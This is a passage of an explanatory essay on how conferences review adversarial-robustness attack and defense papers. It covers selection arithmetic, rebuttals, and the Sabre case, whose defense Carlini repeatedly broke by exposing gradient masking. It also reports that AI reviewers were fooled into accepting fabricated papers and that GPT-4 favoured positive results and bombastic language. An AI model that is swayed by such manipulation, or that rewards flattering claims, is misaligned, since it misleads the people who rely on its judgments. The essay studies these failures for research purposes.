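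|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Accepted if reviewers catch no weak tests | 4 | 48 | 92% |
| Accepted if reviewers catch half of them | 4 | 24 | 86% |
| Accepted if reviewers catch 90% of them | 4 | 4.8 | 55% |

Catching half of the weak tests is a real achievement, yet the accepted papers are still worse tested than the submissions. The ratio of weakly to strongly tested papers shows why. If reviewers catch a share $c$ of the weak tests, the ratio among accepted papers is

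$$\frac{80}{20}\times\frac{0.60}{0.20}\times(1-c)=12\,(1-c).$$

The submissions contain four weak tests for every strong one. A weak test is three times as likely to produce a large gain, so a preference for large gains raises the ratio to 12. Reviewers would have to catch two thirds of the weak tests to bring the ratio back to 4, and eleven twelfths to make weak and strong tests equally common.

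Adding chance to the example lowers the share of accepted papers that are weakly tested. If no weak tests are caught and the committee accepts 40% of papers with a large gain and 10% of the others, it accepts about 26 papers, and 87.5% of them are weakly tested, down from 92%. The share falls because a committee that follows its preference for large gains less consistently also selects less strongly for weak tests. The complaint that review is a lottery and the complaint that it is biased therefore cannot both be true in their strongest forms.

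Preferring large gains can help a committee find good defenses. If the weakly tested defenses are as good on average as the strongly tested ones, 16 of the 80 really offer a large gain over a fixed baseline. Weak tests can only overstate robustness, so they won't hide those gains. The 52 papers with a large gain then include 20 real successes, or 38%, compared with 20% of the submissions. The committee's preference nearly doubles the share of good defenses, but it also raises the share of papers with a false large gain from 32% to 62%. This helps readers looking for promising ideas but hurts those who take the reported numbers literally.

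The same arithmetic applies to attack papers if the weak test is a judge that wrongly counts harmless replies as successes. In the defense example, a team that switches from a weak test to a strong one cuts its chance of reporting a large gain from 60% to 20%. Registered reports would remove this penalty for using the strong test, because reviewers accept a study before seeing its results.

All these numbers are invented. How closely the example resembles a real conference depends on how strongly reviewers prefer large gains and how often they notice weak tests.

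### Trying again after a rejection

A rejected paper can go to another conference. If each committee has a 15% chance of accepting a paper with a flawed evaluation, and the committees decide independently, the chance that at least one of four accepts it is

$$1-0.85^4\approx 48\%.$$

In 2021, a paper that one NeurIPS committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other committee. That figure covers all rejected papers, whether sound or flawed.

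The 48% is too high if some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose that half of the flawed papers have a flaw so obvious that they are never accepted, and the other half have a 30% chance of acceptance each time. The average chance on the first try is still 15%, but only 38% of all the flawed papers get in within four tries. The 48% is also too high if authors fix the flaw between submissions.

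Resubmission helps good papers too. A sound paper with a 30% chance each time has a 76% chance of getting in within four tries. It is twice as likely to get in on the first try as a flawed paper with a 15% chance each time, but only 1.6 times as likely within four tries. Resubmission therefore corrects many unlucky rejections but makes review a weaker filter. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, but that figure does not separate the unlucky papers from the flawed ones.

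*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) models this process formally. In the simplest version, authors know how good their paper is and either keep submitting it until the conference accepts it or go straight to a less prestigious venue that is certain to take it. Repeated submission lets in papers below the standard the conference sets, so the standard it achieves is lower. To achieve a given standard, the conference therefore has to set a higher one, which means rejecting more good papers on each try.

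### What security reviewers look for

Reviewers' own accounts give some idea of what they prefer. For *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (2022), Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues asked 21 people who had served on the program committees of leading security conferences between 2015 and 2019 which criteria they used to judge papers. Nineteen mentioned novelty, nine correctness, seven the evaluation and six the writing. No other criterion came up more than four times.

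The question was open-ended, so these counts measure which criteria reviewers thought to mention, not how much weight they give each one. A reviewer may leave out correctness because they take it for granted. One of the nine who mentioned it said that if a paper is wrong, it "does not really matter what else is in the paper". The large gap between novelty and correctness disappeared when the interviewers asked about reviewers' responsibilities instead, with nine people mentioning correctness and eight mentioning novelty.

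People also used "novelty" to mean different things, including a new problem, a new solution, a new insight or simply something surprising. One reviewer explicitly counted a new attack as novel. A surprising failure is novel too, so favoring novelty differs from favoring positive results. But a careful test of a familiar defense is at a disadvantage under most of these definitions, whatever the result.

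The reviewers were much more specific about what would make them reject a paper, naming 52 "red flags" and 16 criteria for judging papers. The red flags include small advances over earlier work, which would count against a defense with a modest but honest gain. They also include insufficient experiments, a badly chosen benchmark and a missing attack model, which would count against a weak test. Two of the 21 reviewers said that reviewers at such competitive conferences tend to look for reasons to reject. Such a reviewer might well criticize a poor evaluation. However, one of the two added that the easy targets are a missing citation or an experiment the reviewer would have liked to see, and neither reliably shows that the main result is wrong.

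Several reviewers also described decisions about middling papers as random. Some said authors exploit this by resubmitting a paper almost unchanged until it is accepted. One reviewer was reluctant to blame them, because their jobs depend on publication and the strategy works.

Soneji and colleagues interviewed 21 of the 70 people they invited, and those who agreed may have had stronger views than most. The interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, and only one participant listed AI security as a research interest. The study is good evidence that security reviewers lack a shared standard, but weak evidence about how they treat attack and defense papers in particular.

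### Little direct evidence from machine learning

The available studies of machine-learning conferences test the first premise only indirectly. A direct test would give reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ only in whether they report a success or a failure.

The best evidence on novelty is a side result in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026). In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate each paper's technical and empirical "novelty and significance" separately from its overall score. For each of the two ratings, Liu and Zhai took 100 papers that reviewers agreed were high and 100 that they agreed were low. Predictions of ICLR's decision based only on a paper's group were correct 93.5% of the time for technical novelty and 97.0% of the time for empirical novelty. When all the reviewers rated a paper low, ICLR almost always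 rejected it.

This doesn't show that novelty caused the decisions. The researchers deliberately picked extreme cases, and they argue that reviewers' novelty ratings are hard to separate from their opinion of the whole paper. A reviewer who dislikes a paper's experiments may give it low scores on everything, including novelty.

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) used a language model to classify the strengths and weaknesses that ICLR reviewers mention. One of the top two categories covered novelty and contribution, and the other covered experiments and evaluation. The classification also includes complaints about small gains. The most common criticisms of experiments were weak baselines, too few datasets and missing ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. Reviewers do object to poor evaluations,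 but adding datasets would not fix a defense evaluation that uses a weak attack.

The clearest measurement of how often papers report positive results comes from a different part of machine learning. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim studied research on using machine learning to solve the equations that describe fluids and similar systems. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. They also reviewed 82 articles specifically on fluids. According to the summary in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93% of these articles claimed to outperform standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

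As in the invented example, success is nearly universal and most tests are weak. Reviewers may not be responsible for this pattern, though. McGreivy and Hakim distinguish between negative results that nobody publishes and those that researchers present as positive. In both cases, the selection can happen before a reviewer sees anything. Researchers who expect rejection may not submit, so even a complete set of conference decisions would miss part of the effect.

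The first premise is therefore plausible but largely untested for attack and defense papers. Reviewers say they value novelty, and they do criticize small gains. But nobody has measured how much a defense paper's chance of acceptance improves when its reported robust accuracy goes up and everything else is held constant.

### Rewards for breaking a defense

Security researchers can earn publication and prizes by breaking someone else's defense, an incentive that many fields lack. Athalye and colleagues' audit of the ICLR 2018 defenses appeared at ICML the same year and won one of its best paper awards. Outside security, a 2021 paper that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning also won an award.

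This incentive partly counters the criticism that conferences publish only good news. It also makes the field's failures unusually visible, so a long list of broken defenses doesn't by itself show that security researchers test their work less well than other researchers do.

This remedy does nothing for a team that finds a weakness in its own defense, and little for anyone who breaks a single obscure defense. It also leaves the original paper published, because machine-learning conferences generally have no process for retracting or correcting a flawed paper and can't force its authors to withdraw it after acceptance.

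Critiques can also get much less attention than the work they criticize. A 2019 paper argued that adversarial examples come from useful patterns in the data that people don't notice. A peer-reviewed critique of it has 2% as many citations, though the original's unusual influence must explain part of the gap.

### A category for negative results

In 2026, NeurIPS tried to make more room for failures by asking main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types. Most papers are "general". The other four types are theory, work inspired by a practical use, bold concepts that a single paper can't fully validate, and negative results. All five use the same review form, but NeurIPS tells reviewers to interpret the criteria differently for each. Authors cannot switch types after submitting.

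A negative result must go beyond reporting a failed experiment and provide a deeper analysis, through careful experiments, proofs or both. It must change how researchers approach an important question and contradict something many of them believe, but it does not have to offer a solution. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which can only draw straight boundaries, cannot separate data that need a curved one. The proof would be correct, clear and important, but it would not qualify because nobody would find it surprising.

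The NeurIPS (2026) announcement names two older papers that would have fit the category. One proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The other showed that the usual explanations of why neural networks work well on new data could not be right. Both papers are famous, which suggests that the standard is high.

A team whose own defense turned out to be weak would rarely qualify for this category. It would have the best chance if the defense was based on an idea that many researchers trusted and the team could explain why no version of the idea can work. The category suits broad audits and impossibility proofs better than reports of individual failures.

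The high bar is reasonable because failed ideas far outnumber successful ones and most teach little, so accepting all of them would overwhelm reviewers and readers. But the bar limits how much the category can correct the published record. In the invented example, 16 of the 20 strongly tested defenses showed no large gain, and the committee rejected all 16. If it accepted four of them, the weakly tested share of accepted papers would fall from 92% to 86%, the same improvement as catching half of the weak tests. Accepting all 16 would lower the share to 71%. But a rule that admits only surprising failures would probably let in very few of the 16.

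### A track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a different remedy in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They doubt that conferences can keep out bad papers, because reviewers are unpaid, have only a few weeks and are too few for the number of submissions. They want conferences to create a prominent place for correcting errors afterward.

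Critics would submit papers to the track that challenge earlier work, including their own. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct and rigorous, addresses the central claims, helps future research and concerns influential work. The researchers being criticized could take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The track would cover more than failures to reproduce a result, since a reproducible result may still rest on an unrealistic assumption, and a paper may never state a testable claim. InstaHide, which won a Bell Labs prize in 2020, is a method for hiding private training data. Nicholas Carlini criticized it for lacking a testable claim. Its designers called it private without defining what that meant, so no attack could count as breaking it.

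One objection is that the main tracks already accept important refutations. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that refutations are still harder to publish than they should be, because some reviewers don't care about the paper being refuted and a few have ties to it. They concede that much of their evidence is anecdotal, partly because such disputes mostly take place on blogs and social media. The objection is stronger in security research than in other fields, since large audits have done well in the main tracks, but it is weaker for a single broken defense that no audit includes.

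Another worry is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposed criteria would exclude quibbles about minor details, and the original authors would have a right to respond. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on who reviews the critiques. The proposal recommends a pilot.

Refutations can also be wrong. The proposal cites a critique of an image defense called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". The critics initially reported that the defense was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Breaks are therefore not always easy to check. It is easy to confirm that a single altered image fools a model, but a claim about how far robust accuracy falls depends on code that can have bugs.

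NeurIPS has since adopted something narrower, a 2026 reproducibility track that has no separate standards for critiques and gives the original authors no special role. NeurIPS describes the track as the latest of several attempts to make reproducibility work worth doing, after a move to the journal TMLR in 2023 and a separate conference at Princeton in 2025. Getting a critique into TMLR can still be hard. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who submitted one because the journal invites reproducibility studies, and had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers before TMLR accepted it.

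## Whether reviewers catch weak evaluations in the time they have

In the invented set of 100 defense papers, reviewers had to catch two thirds of the weak tests to keep the accepted papers as well tested as the submissions. A reviewer can catch a weak test by breaking the defense with a better attack, or by noticing from the paper that the designers never properly tried to break it. Reviewers usually don't have time to build an attack. They can spot a missing or botched test in minutes, but they sometimes miss it.

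### The hours available

ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17,310 people wrote 90,822 reviews for the main track, about five each. AAAI, another large AI conference, received about 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting.

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of reviewers. According to a fact sheet from ICLR (2026), submissions rose by 68% in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the number of reviewers rose by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. If each paper still got the same number of reviews, the average reviewer had 42% more reviews to write. ICLR says it has limited every author to 20 submissions for 2027, with a stricter limit for new submitters, because the growth in submissions "has begun to strain the review system". ICLR set the paper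 deadline for 25 September 2026 and scheduled the release of reviews for 5 November, 41 days later.

AI may widen the gap between how much research is produced and how much people can review. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set AI agents to work on several scientific fields and within weeks had more drafts and proofs than they could review in months (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*).

Conferences rarely publish how long a review takes. As a rough guide, a reviewer who spent six hours on each of five papers would work most of a week, usually unpaid. Six hours may be enough to read a defense paper closely, but an adaptive attack needs working code. When Olszewski and colleagues allowed an hour for setup and debugging, 56% of the code they had found did not run. Even with working code, the reviewer would still have to understand the defense, think of an attack and tune it. Experienced auditors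 can also fail at first, as Carlini and Wagner did with one of the ten detectors in 2017.

A specialist who already knows the code can be much faster. One broke a version of a published defense on the day its designers released it. But a conference can't count on finding such a specialist for every defense paper. A more realistic question is whether reviewers notice a bad test when the evidence is in front of them.

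### Sabre, a defense with impossible results

Sabre filters an image or a sound recording before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers claimed it was three times as robust as the best existing defense. They reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2024 conference.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of the published results were mathematically impossible. One was an accuracy of about 92.66% against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain gray square. If $g$ is the picture in which every value is 0.5, then $g$ is a permitted version of every test image, and

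$$\mathrm{RA}(f)\le\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(g)=y_i\big].$$

The classifier can give the gray square only one label. With ten equally common classes, that label is right for a tenth of the images, so no defense can have a robust accuracy above 10%.

Sabre reported another impossible result, this time on spoken commands. Its classifier was right 83.57% of the time on ordinary recordings and 95.68% under an attack with 20 steps, so the attack did worse than no attack. Robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave a recording unchanged.

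The designers had written that Sabre was "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks", but they had not designed an attack for Sabre. They used "adaptive" to mean AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks, which its inventors regard as a complement to adaptive attacks. The designers also compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defense that the 2020 audit had broken. They told Carlini that they knew about the break, but they hadn't mentioned it in the paper or tried a similar attack on Sabre.

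A mistake in the evaluation code caused the high scores. Sabre's filter has a usable gradient, but the code replaced it with a crude estimate meant for filters that lack one. Carlini removed the replacement with a one-line change, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0%. The same correction brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

The designers accepted that the attack worked and changed the code. They did so three times, and Carlini broke each new version:

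| Version of the code | What the designers changed | What Carlini changed in the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | Used the filter's real gradient | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Added a step that rounds pixel values | Ignored the rounding when calculating the gradient | Attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 21% of MNIST images |
| Third (late May 2024) | Rounded to eight levels inside the filter, among many other changes | Switched the rounding off while searching for altered images | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
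| Fourth (4 June 2024) | Removed the rounding | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The rounding step did not appear in the published paper. The designers told Carlini that it had always been part of Sabre but was too minor to describe. In the second version, the rounding function's gradient pointed away from the images that would fool the model, which was the most extreme gradient masking Carlini had ever seen. The 21% attack success rate on MNIST was also higher than the 13% a 2017 paper had reported for rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to make the rounding less effective.

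When the designers took the rounding out again, they said this fourth version matched the original experiments. Carlini doubts it, because this version scored 100% under an attack for which the paper had reported 93%. Carlini admits not knowing why reversing the steps worked. The designers did not agree to check the altered images that Carlini sent them.

The designers replied to the criticisms of their evaluation, and Carlini printed the reply in full. They argued that ordinary recordings also contain noise and that Sabre filters noisier recordings more strongly, which would explain why accuracy rose under attack. They accepted the argument about the gray square in theory, but said that no attack was guaranteed to find such a picture. They considered designing an attack for Sabre beyond the paper's scope and left it to future work.

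The noise explanation may well describe how the filter behaves, but it doesn't support the claim of robustness, because an attacker can add no noise. The reply about the gray square amounts to conceding that the 92.66% figure applied only to the attacks the designers ran. Carlini is the only source for the private conversations, and the designers might remember them differently. But the impossible results are in the published paper, so readers can check them without trusting Carlini.

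Sabre was the second such case at IEEE S&P in two years. Carlini had already used a language model to help break AI-Guardian, an image defense the conference accepted for 2023. He describes that paper's evaluation as visibly flawed too.

### What a checklist would have exposed

In their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues included a checklist for designers, readers and reviewers. A reviewer with that checklist and the Sabre paper, but no code, could have made most of these observations:

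| Check | What the Sabre paper contained |
|---|---|
| Is accuracy near guessing when the attacker can turn any image gray? | 92.66% |
| Do attacks with many steps do more damage than attacks with one? | Accuracy was higher after 100 steps than after one |
| Do the scores of older defenses match earlier papers? | About 30% for adversarial training on MNIST, where earlier work had found over 90% |
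| Did the designers build an attack for this defense? | No |
| Did they try an attack that doesn't use the gradient, and one that sees only the final label? | No |
| Did they try random noise? | No |
| Did they test the defense with parts removed? | Not according to Carlini; the designers point to an appendix |
| Are the attacks different enough from each other? | Several were nearly identical |

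The first three rows concern numbers that look wrong, at least to someone who knows the field. Sabre's designers explained the low score in the third row by saying that they had trained the older defense against a weaker attack, with 7 steps instead of 40. The weaker training accounts for the score, but it also made Sabre's advantage look larger than it was. Most of the other rows concern missing tests, which a reviewer can fail to notice even after reading the whole paper.

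Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist and pictures of the paper's results, and it correctly explained both impossible results. Carlini made the task easier by telling GPT-4 that the evaluation might be flawed and where to look. Still, the explanation required no new attack and very little time.

Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for missing Sabre's worst flaws. The reviewers may have lacked the right expertise, or been less critical because the results were so good. Carlini suspects that reviewers find near-perfect robustness more tempting than a marginal improvement. None of this shows how often IEEE S&P reviewers miss bad evaluations, because people write papers about the ones reviewers accept, not the ones they reject.

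A checklist is best at catching the worst evaluations. Most of the designers in the 2020 audit had attempted adaptive attacks, so they could all have ticked a box for "adaptive attack". Sabre's designers would probably have ticked it too, given what they thought the term meant. A more useful form would have authors describe the attack they designed and explain why it might have worked.

Ticked boxes are also unreliable. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) judged that about 16 of 119 checklist answers in 15 NeurIPS papers were wrong. All 119 answers were "yes". GPT-4 disagreed with three quarters of the wrong answers, or about 12. But its overall accuracy was 86.6%, the same as the authors', so it must also have made about 16 mistakes. If all the answers were a plain yes or no, around 12 of those mistakes were false alarms. A reviewer who spent a few minutes following up every disagreement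 would have found a real problem about half the time, which makes the check worthwhile.

### How many planted errors people find

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by adding some to a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. The best-known experiments come from medicine. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and according to *The Peer Review Process* no reviewer found more than five.

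*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three real articles, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each article. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found an average of between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

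A conference paper has several reviewers, so a panel can do better than any one of them. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a given error, and they search independently, the chance that at least one of three finds it is

$$1-0.7^3\approx 66\%.$$

This is almost exactly the two thirds that reviewers needed in the invented example, but it is optimistic because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that a third of the errors are so plain that 90% of reviewers find each one, and nobody finds the rest. The average reviewer still finds 30% of the errors, but a panel of three finds only 33%. Even when a reviewer finds an error, the committee may not reject the paper because of it.

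Weak attacks could easily be among the errors that no reviewer finds. Kim and colleagues mention the only result from machine learning, an experiment at a major conference in which one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. The experiment used a single flaw, which may have been unusually hard to spot, so it is weaker evidence about reviewers in general than the medical trials are. But if weak attacks were equally hard to notice, a panel of four reviewers would catch about 5% of them.

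Training may only slightly improve reviewers' ability to find errors, according to a review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical studies. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their work. Sending reviewers the 2019 checklist may therefore do little to improve defense papers, and a conference would probably have to make reviewers answer the checklist's questions.

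### AI reviewers and missing tests

AI reviewers can check every submission for errors at little cost, and some now find most of the errors that researchers plant to test them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half of them in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included wrong formulas, inconsistent numbers and misdescribed citations. The best of eleven systems found 81.1% of the errors in the machine-learning papers.

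The instructions made a large difference. The best system was GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, and the same model found 63.9% when the researchers simply asked for a referee's report. A coding agent built on another model went from 34.4% to 73.3% with better instructions. False alarms were fairly rare overall, but the panel judged 67% of the mathematical complaints about unaltered machine-learning papers to be wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether the systems notice missing controls or inadequate experiments, the problem that matters most for defense papers, because such judgments rarely have one clear answer.

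*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) comes closer to that problem. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. The best AI review system found 71 and the worst found 30. The systems often found different errors, so together they caught 93.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure. Without those statements, a careful reader should wonder whether the authors had run several analyses and reported the best one, but no system flagged this.

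A missing adaptive attack is an omission too, and a paper that describes five standard attacks and reports good results can be internally consistent without one. The experiment doesn't prove that AI reviewers would miss this, because seven errors from psychology are a tiny sample and the systems did find other omissions. The fault is also well known, so a model's training data may include many complaints about it.

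A direct question can prompt a reviewer to look for what a paper omits. In 2023, Liu and Shah found that GPT-4 was more useful when they asked it to check for something specific than when they asked for a general review. A conference could ask an AI reviewer to list every attack in a defense paper and say which ones the designers built for that defense. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works on a large set of defense papers, although the audits have identified dozens of papers with broken defenses that could be used to test it.

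AI reviewers would create work as well as save it. The best system in Litvak's experiment found about seven planted errors per paper but made about 51 comments. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, and a human reviewer would have to read them all. AI reviewers can also share people's weaknesses. When Liu and Shah asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two abstracts, it was wrong in six of ten cases. One mistake came from a preference for positive results and another from being swayed by bombastic language. Newer models may do better, but *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites experiments in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers written to fool them.

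Some faults don't show in the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also describes audits of research by AI systems, based on a balanced set of cases. The audits were right 53.7% of the time when working from the manuscript alone, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time with access to records of how the work was done. Sabre's impossible results were visible in the paper, but the line that caused them was in the code.

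### Whether slower review helps

If haste causes the mistakes in conference papers, papers in a journal without submission deadlines should have fewer. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and from TMLR, a journal that accepts submissions all year. GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass removed doubtful findings and marked mistakes that might change a result or mislead readers.

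| Venue and years | Mistakes found per paper | Mistakes found per paper in 2025 | Papers with a possibly serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2025 | 4.49 | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | 4.68 | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| TMLR, 2022–2025 | 5.28 | 5.5 | 36.0% |

TMLR has the most mistakes overall, partly because the sample has no TMLR papers from before 2022 and the number of mistakes per paper rose over time at all three venues. In 2025, TMLR had more mistakes per paper than one of the conferences and fewer than the other.

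Length could explain the rest, because TMLR accepts longer papers than the conferences do, and a longer paper has more room for mistakes. If mistakes were equally common on every page, TMLR papers would need to be only 13% longer than NeurIPS papers to explain the whole difference between 4.68 and 5.28. Bianchi and colleagues controlled for length at NeurIPS by checking only the first ten pages, and mistakes still became more common over the years. They did not do the same for TMLR.

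The checker is also too inaccurate to support fine comparisons. The researchers examined 316 of its findings and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. When they planted 90 mistakes in papers of their own, it found 60%. If both rates held for every venue, the average TMLR paper would contain about

$$\frac{5.28\times0.832}{0.60}\approx 7.3$$

mistakes, and the order of the venues would stay the same. But a modest difference in accuracy would be enough to change it. If 83% of the findings at NeurIPS were real and only 74% of those at TMLR, the two venues would have the same number of confirmed mistakes per paper. Many false alarms came from misread formulas or unusual notation, which could be more common in one venue than another.

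*To Err Is Human* therefore offers no evidence that review without deadlines reduces mistakes, but it is a weak test of the idea. The researchers who submit to TMLR, and the papers they send, may differ from those at conferences. Accepting papers all year also frees authors from a fixed date without necessarily giving reviewers more time.

The study is even weaker evidence about attacks and defenses. More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics, and most were minor. Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore experimental design, so it would not flag a defense paper for using a badly chosen attack if the paper described the attack correctly.

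Extra time is most likely to help when someone has to use it to run a particular test, as in the major revisions that NDSS still allows. Comparing defenses that went through such a revision with those accepted directly would be a better way to study slow review than counting errors in formulas.

### A trial of AI assistance at ICML

AI could also give reviewers time for harder checks by helping them with routine reading and writing. ICML tried two sets of rules in 2026. Under the strict rules, reviewers could not use language models. Under the looser rules, they could use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

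Kim and colleagues ran a randomized trial within this system. Of 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the looser rules, the conference switched a random 10% to the strict ones. It accepted 27.0% of the papers under the strict rules and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the looser rules were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. In a second comparison, scores also barely differed between reviewers who judged the same 940 papers under different rules.

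Many reviewers broke the rules, so the two groups differed less in practice than their rules did. In an anonymous survey after the review process ended, 22.5% of respondents under the strict rules said they had used a language model, often citing workload or uncertainty about the rules. Among those under the looser rules, 36.5% reported a forbidden use. The rules still had some effect. In a sample of reviews, a program that detects AI-written text classified 52% as human-written for papers under the strict rules and 37% for papers under the looser rules.

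The result is good evidence that letting reviewers use AI for reading and polishing didn't make ICML noticeably more lenient or harsher. Calculated from the published numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from about 1.7 percentage points lower under the strict rules to 2.7 points higher.

The acceptance rate in the ICML trial does not show whether reviewers caught more errors. A conference can accept the same share of papers while choosing different ones, and the researchers had no independent measure of which papers were sound. Defense papers are also a small part of ICML. If 1% of all submissions were defense papers with weak tests, rejecting all of them would lower the acceptance rate by at most one percentage point, too little for this trial to detect.

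Most reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, but the trial did not record how they used the time saved. Under the looser rules, 41% of reviewers said they used AI to check technical correctness, which the rules neither allowed nor forbade. A trial that deliberately left the adaptive attack out of some papers could show whether such checks catch the omission.

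## What rebuttals change

At most machine-learning conferences, a reviewer who notices that a defense paper has no adaptive attack can get one from the authors only during the rebuttal. Critics of conference review say that rebuttals favor quick additions over hard tests. This criticism matters because rebuttals seem to affect whether a fair number of ICLR papers get in, mostly papers that were already close to acceptance.

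### Scores before and after

ICLR publishes its reviews, but when a reviewer changes a score, the public page shows only the new one. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran and colleagues) compares scores saved before and after rebuttals for over 19,000 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) makes the same comparison for part of ACL 2018, a leading conference on language processing.

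| Conference | Reviews with both scores | Raised | Lowered | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 6% | 6% | 87% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17% | 1% | 81% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23% | 1% | 75% |

Most individual scores don't change after a rebuttal, but each paper has about four, so its average changes more often than any single score does. At ICLR 2025, the average score rose for 51% of papers. ICLR accepted 56% of those papers and 8% of the papers whose average stayed the same. Much of that gap reflects a difference that existed before any rebuttal, since the first group started with an average score of 5.21 and the second with 4.30.

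Kargaran and colleagues ranked papers by average score before and after the rebuttals, because a uniform rise in scores would not change which papers get in. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterward, a cutoff close to ICLR's acceptance rate of a little over 30% in both years. The share was over 40% for the top 5% and roughly 10% for the top half. Rank only approximates acceptance, because area chairs consider more than scores. Rebuttals also appear to matter less than the choice of reviewers, since a different committee would have changed about half of the list of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021.

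The most common change at ICLR was from 5 to 6, followed by 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. The scale in those years had no 2, 4, 7 or 9. The acceptance line falls between 5 and 6, so a reviewer who moves from one to the other can decide whether a paper is accepted, which gives authors a strong reason to press for the change. Authors with very low scores often give up. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) studied ICLR 2022, where about 18% of scores rose, but fewer than 3% did in the 3,089 reviews that authors left unanswered. The scale also explains part of the pattern, because many reviewers start at 5, and moving from 5 to 6 takes one point while moving from 3 to 5 takes two.

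A reviewer can raise a paper's overall score without finding its evidence more convincing. ICLR reviewers rate soundness separately, and in 2025 they changed that rating in only 12% of the reviews whose overall score went up. Some may not have bothered to update it. Others may have rewarded the authors for a diligent reply without changing their minds about the experiments.

The ICLR study is observational, and Kargaran and colleagues say their results are correlational, not causal. Better papers may get both better rebuttals and more willing reviewers. An unchanged score also does not show that a reviewer read the reply and found it unconvincing, because for 61% of the unchanged scores in 2025, the reviewer never joined the discussion.

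ICLR 2026 accidentally became a partial test of rebuttals when a leak led the organizers to reset every score to its value before the rebuttals. According to ICLR (2025), the organizers learned on 27 November 2025 of a software flaw that could expose the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Somebody had already used it to collect and release many of the names, and reports of threats and collusion followed. Besides resetting the scores, the organizers froze the discussions and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. They found that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. This doesn't show that rebuttals are unnecessary, because the new area chairs could read the replies that authors had already posted. Which papers were accepted could also have changed a good deal without altering the overall trend.

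### Why reviewers move toward each other

In both studies, the initial scores were the best predictor of whether a reviewer would change a score. Reviewers who initially gave a low score were more likely to raise it, especially if the other reviewers had initially given high ones.

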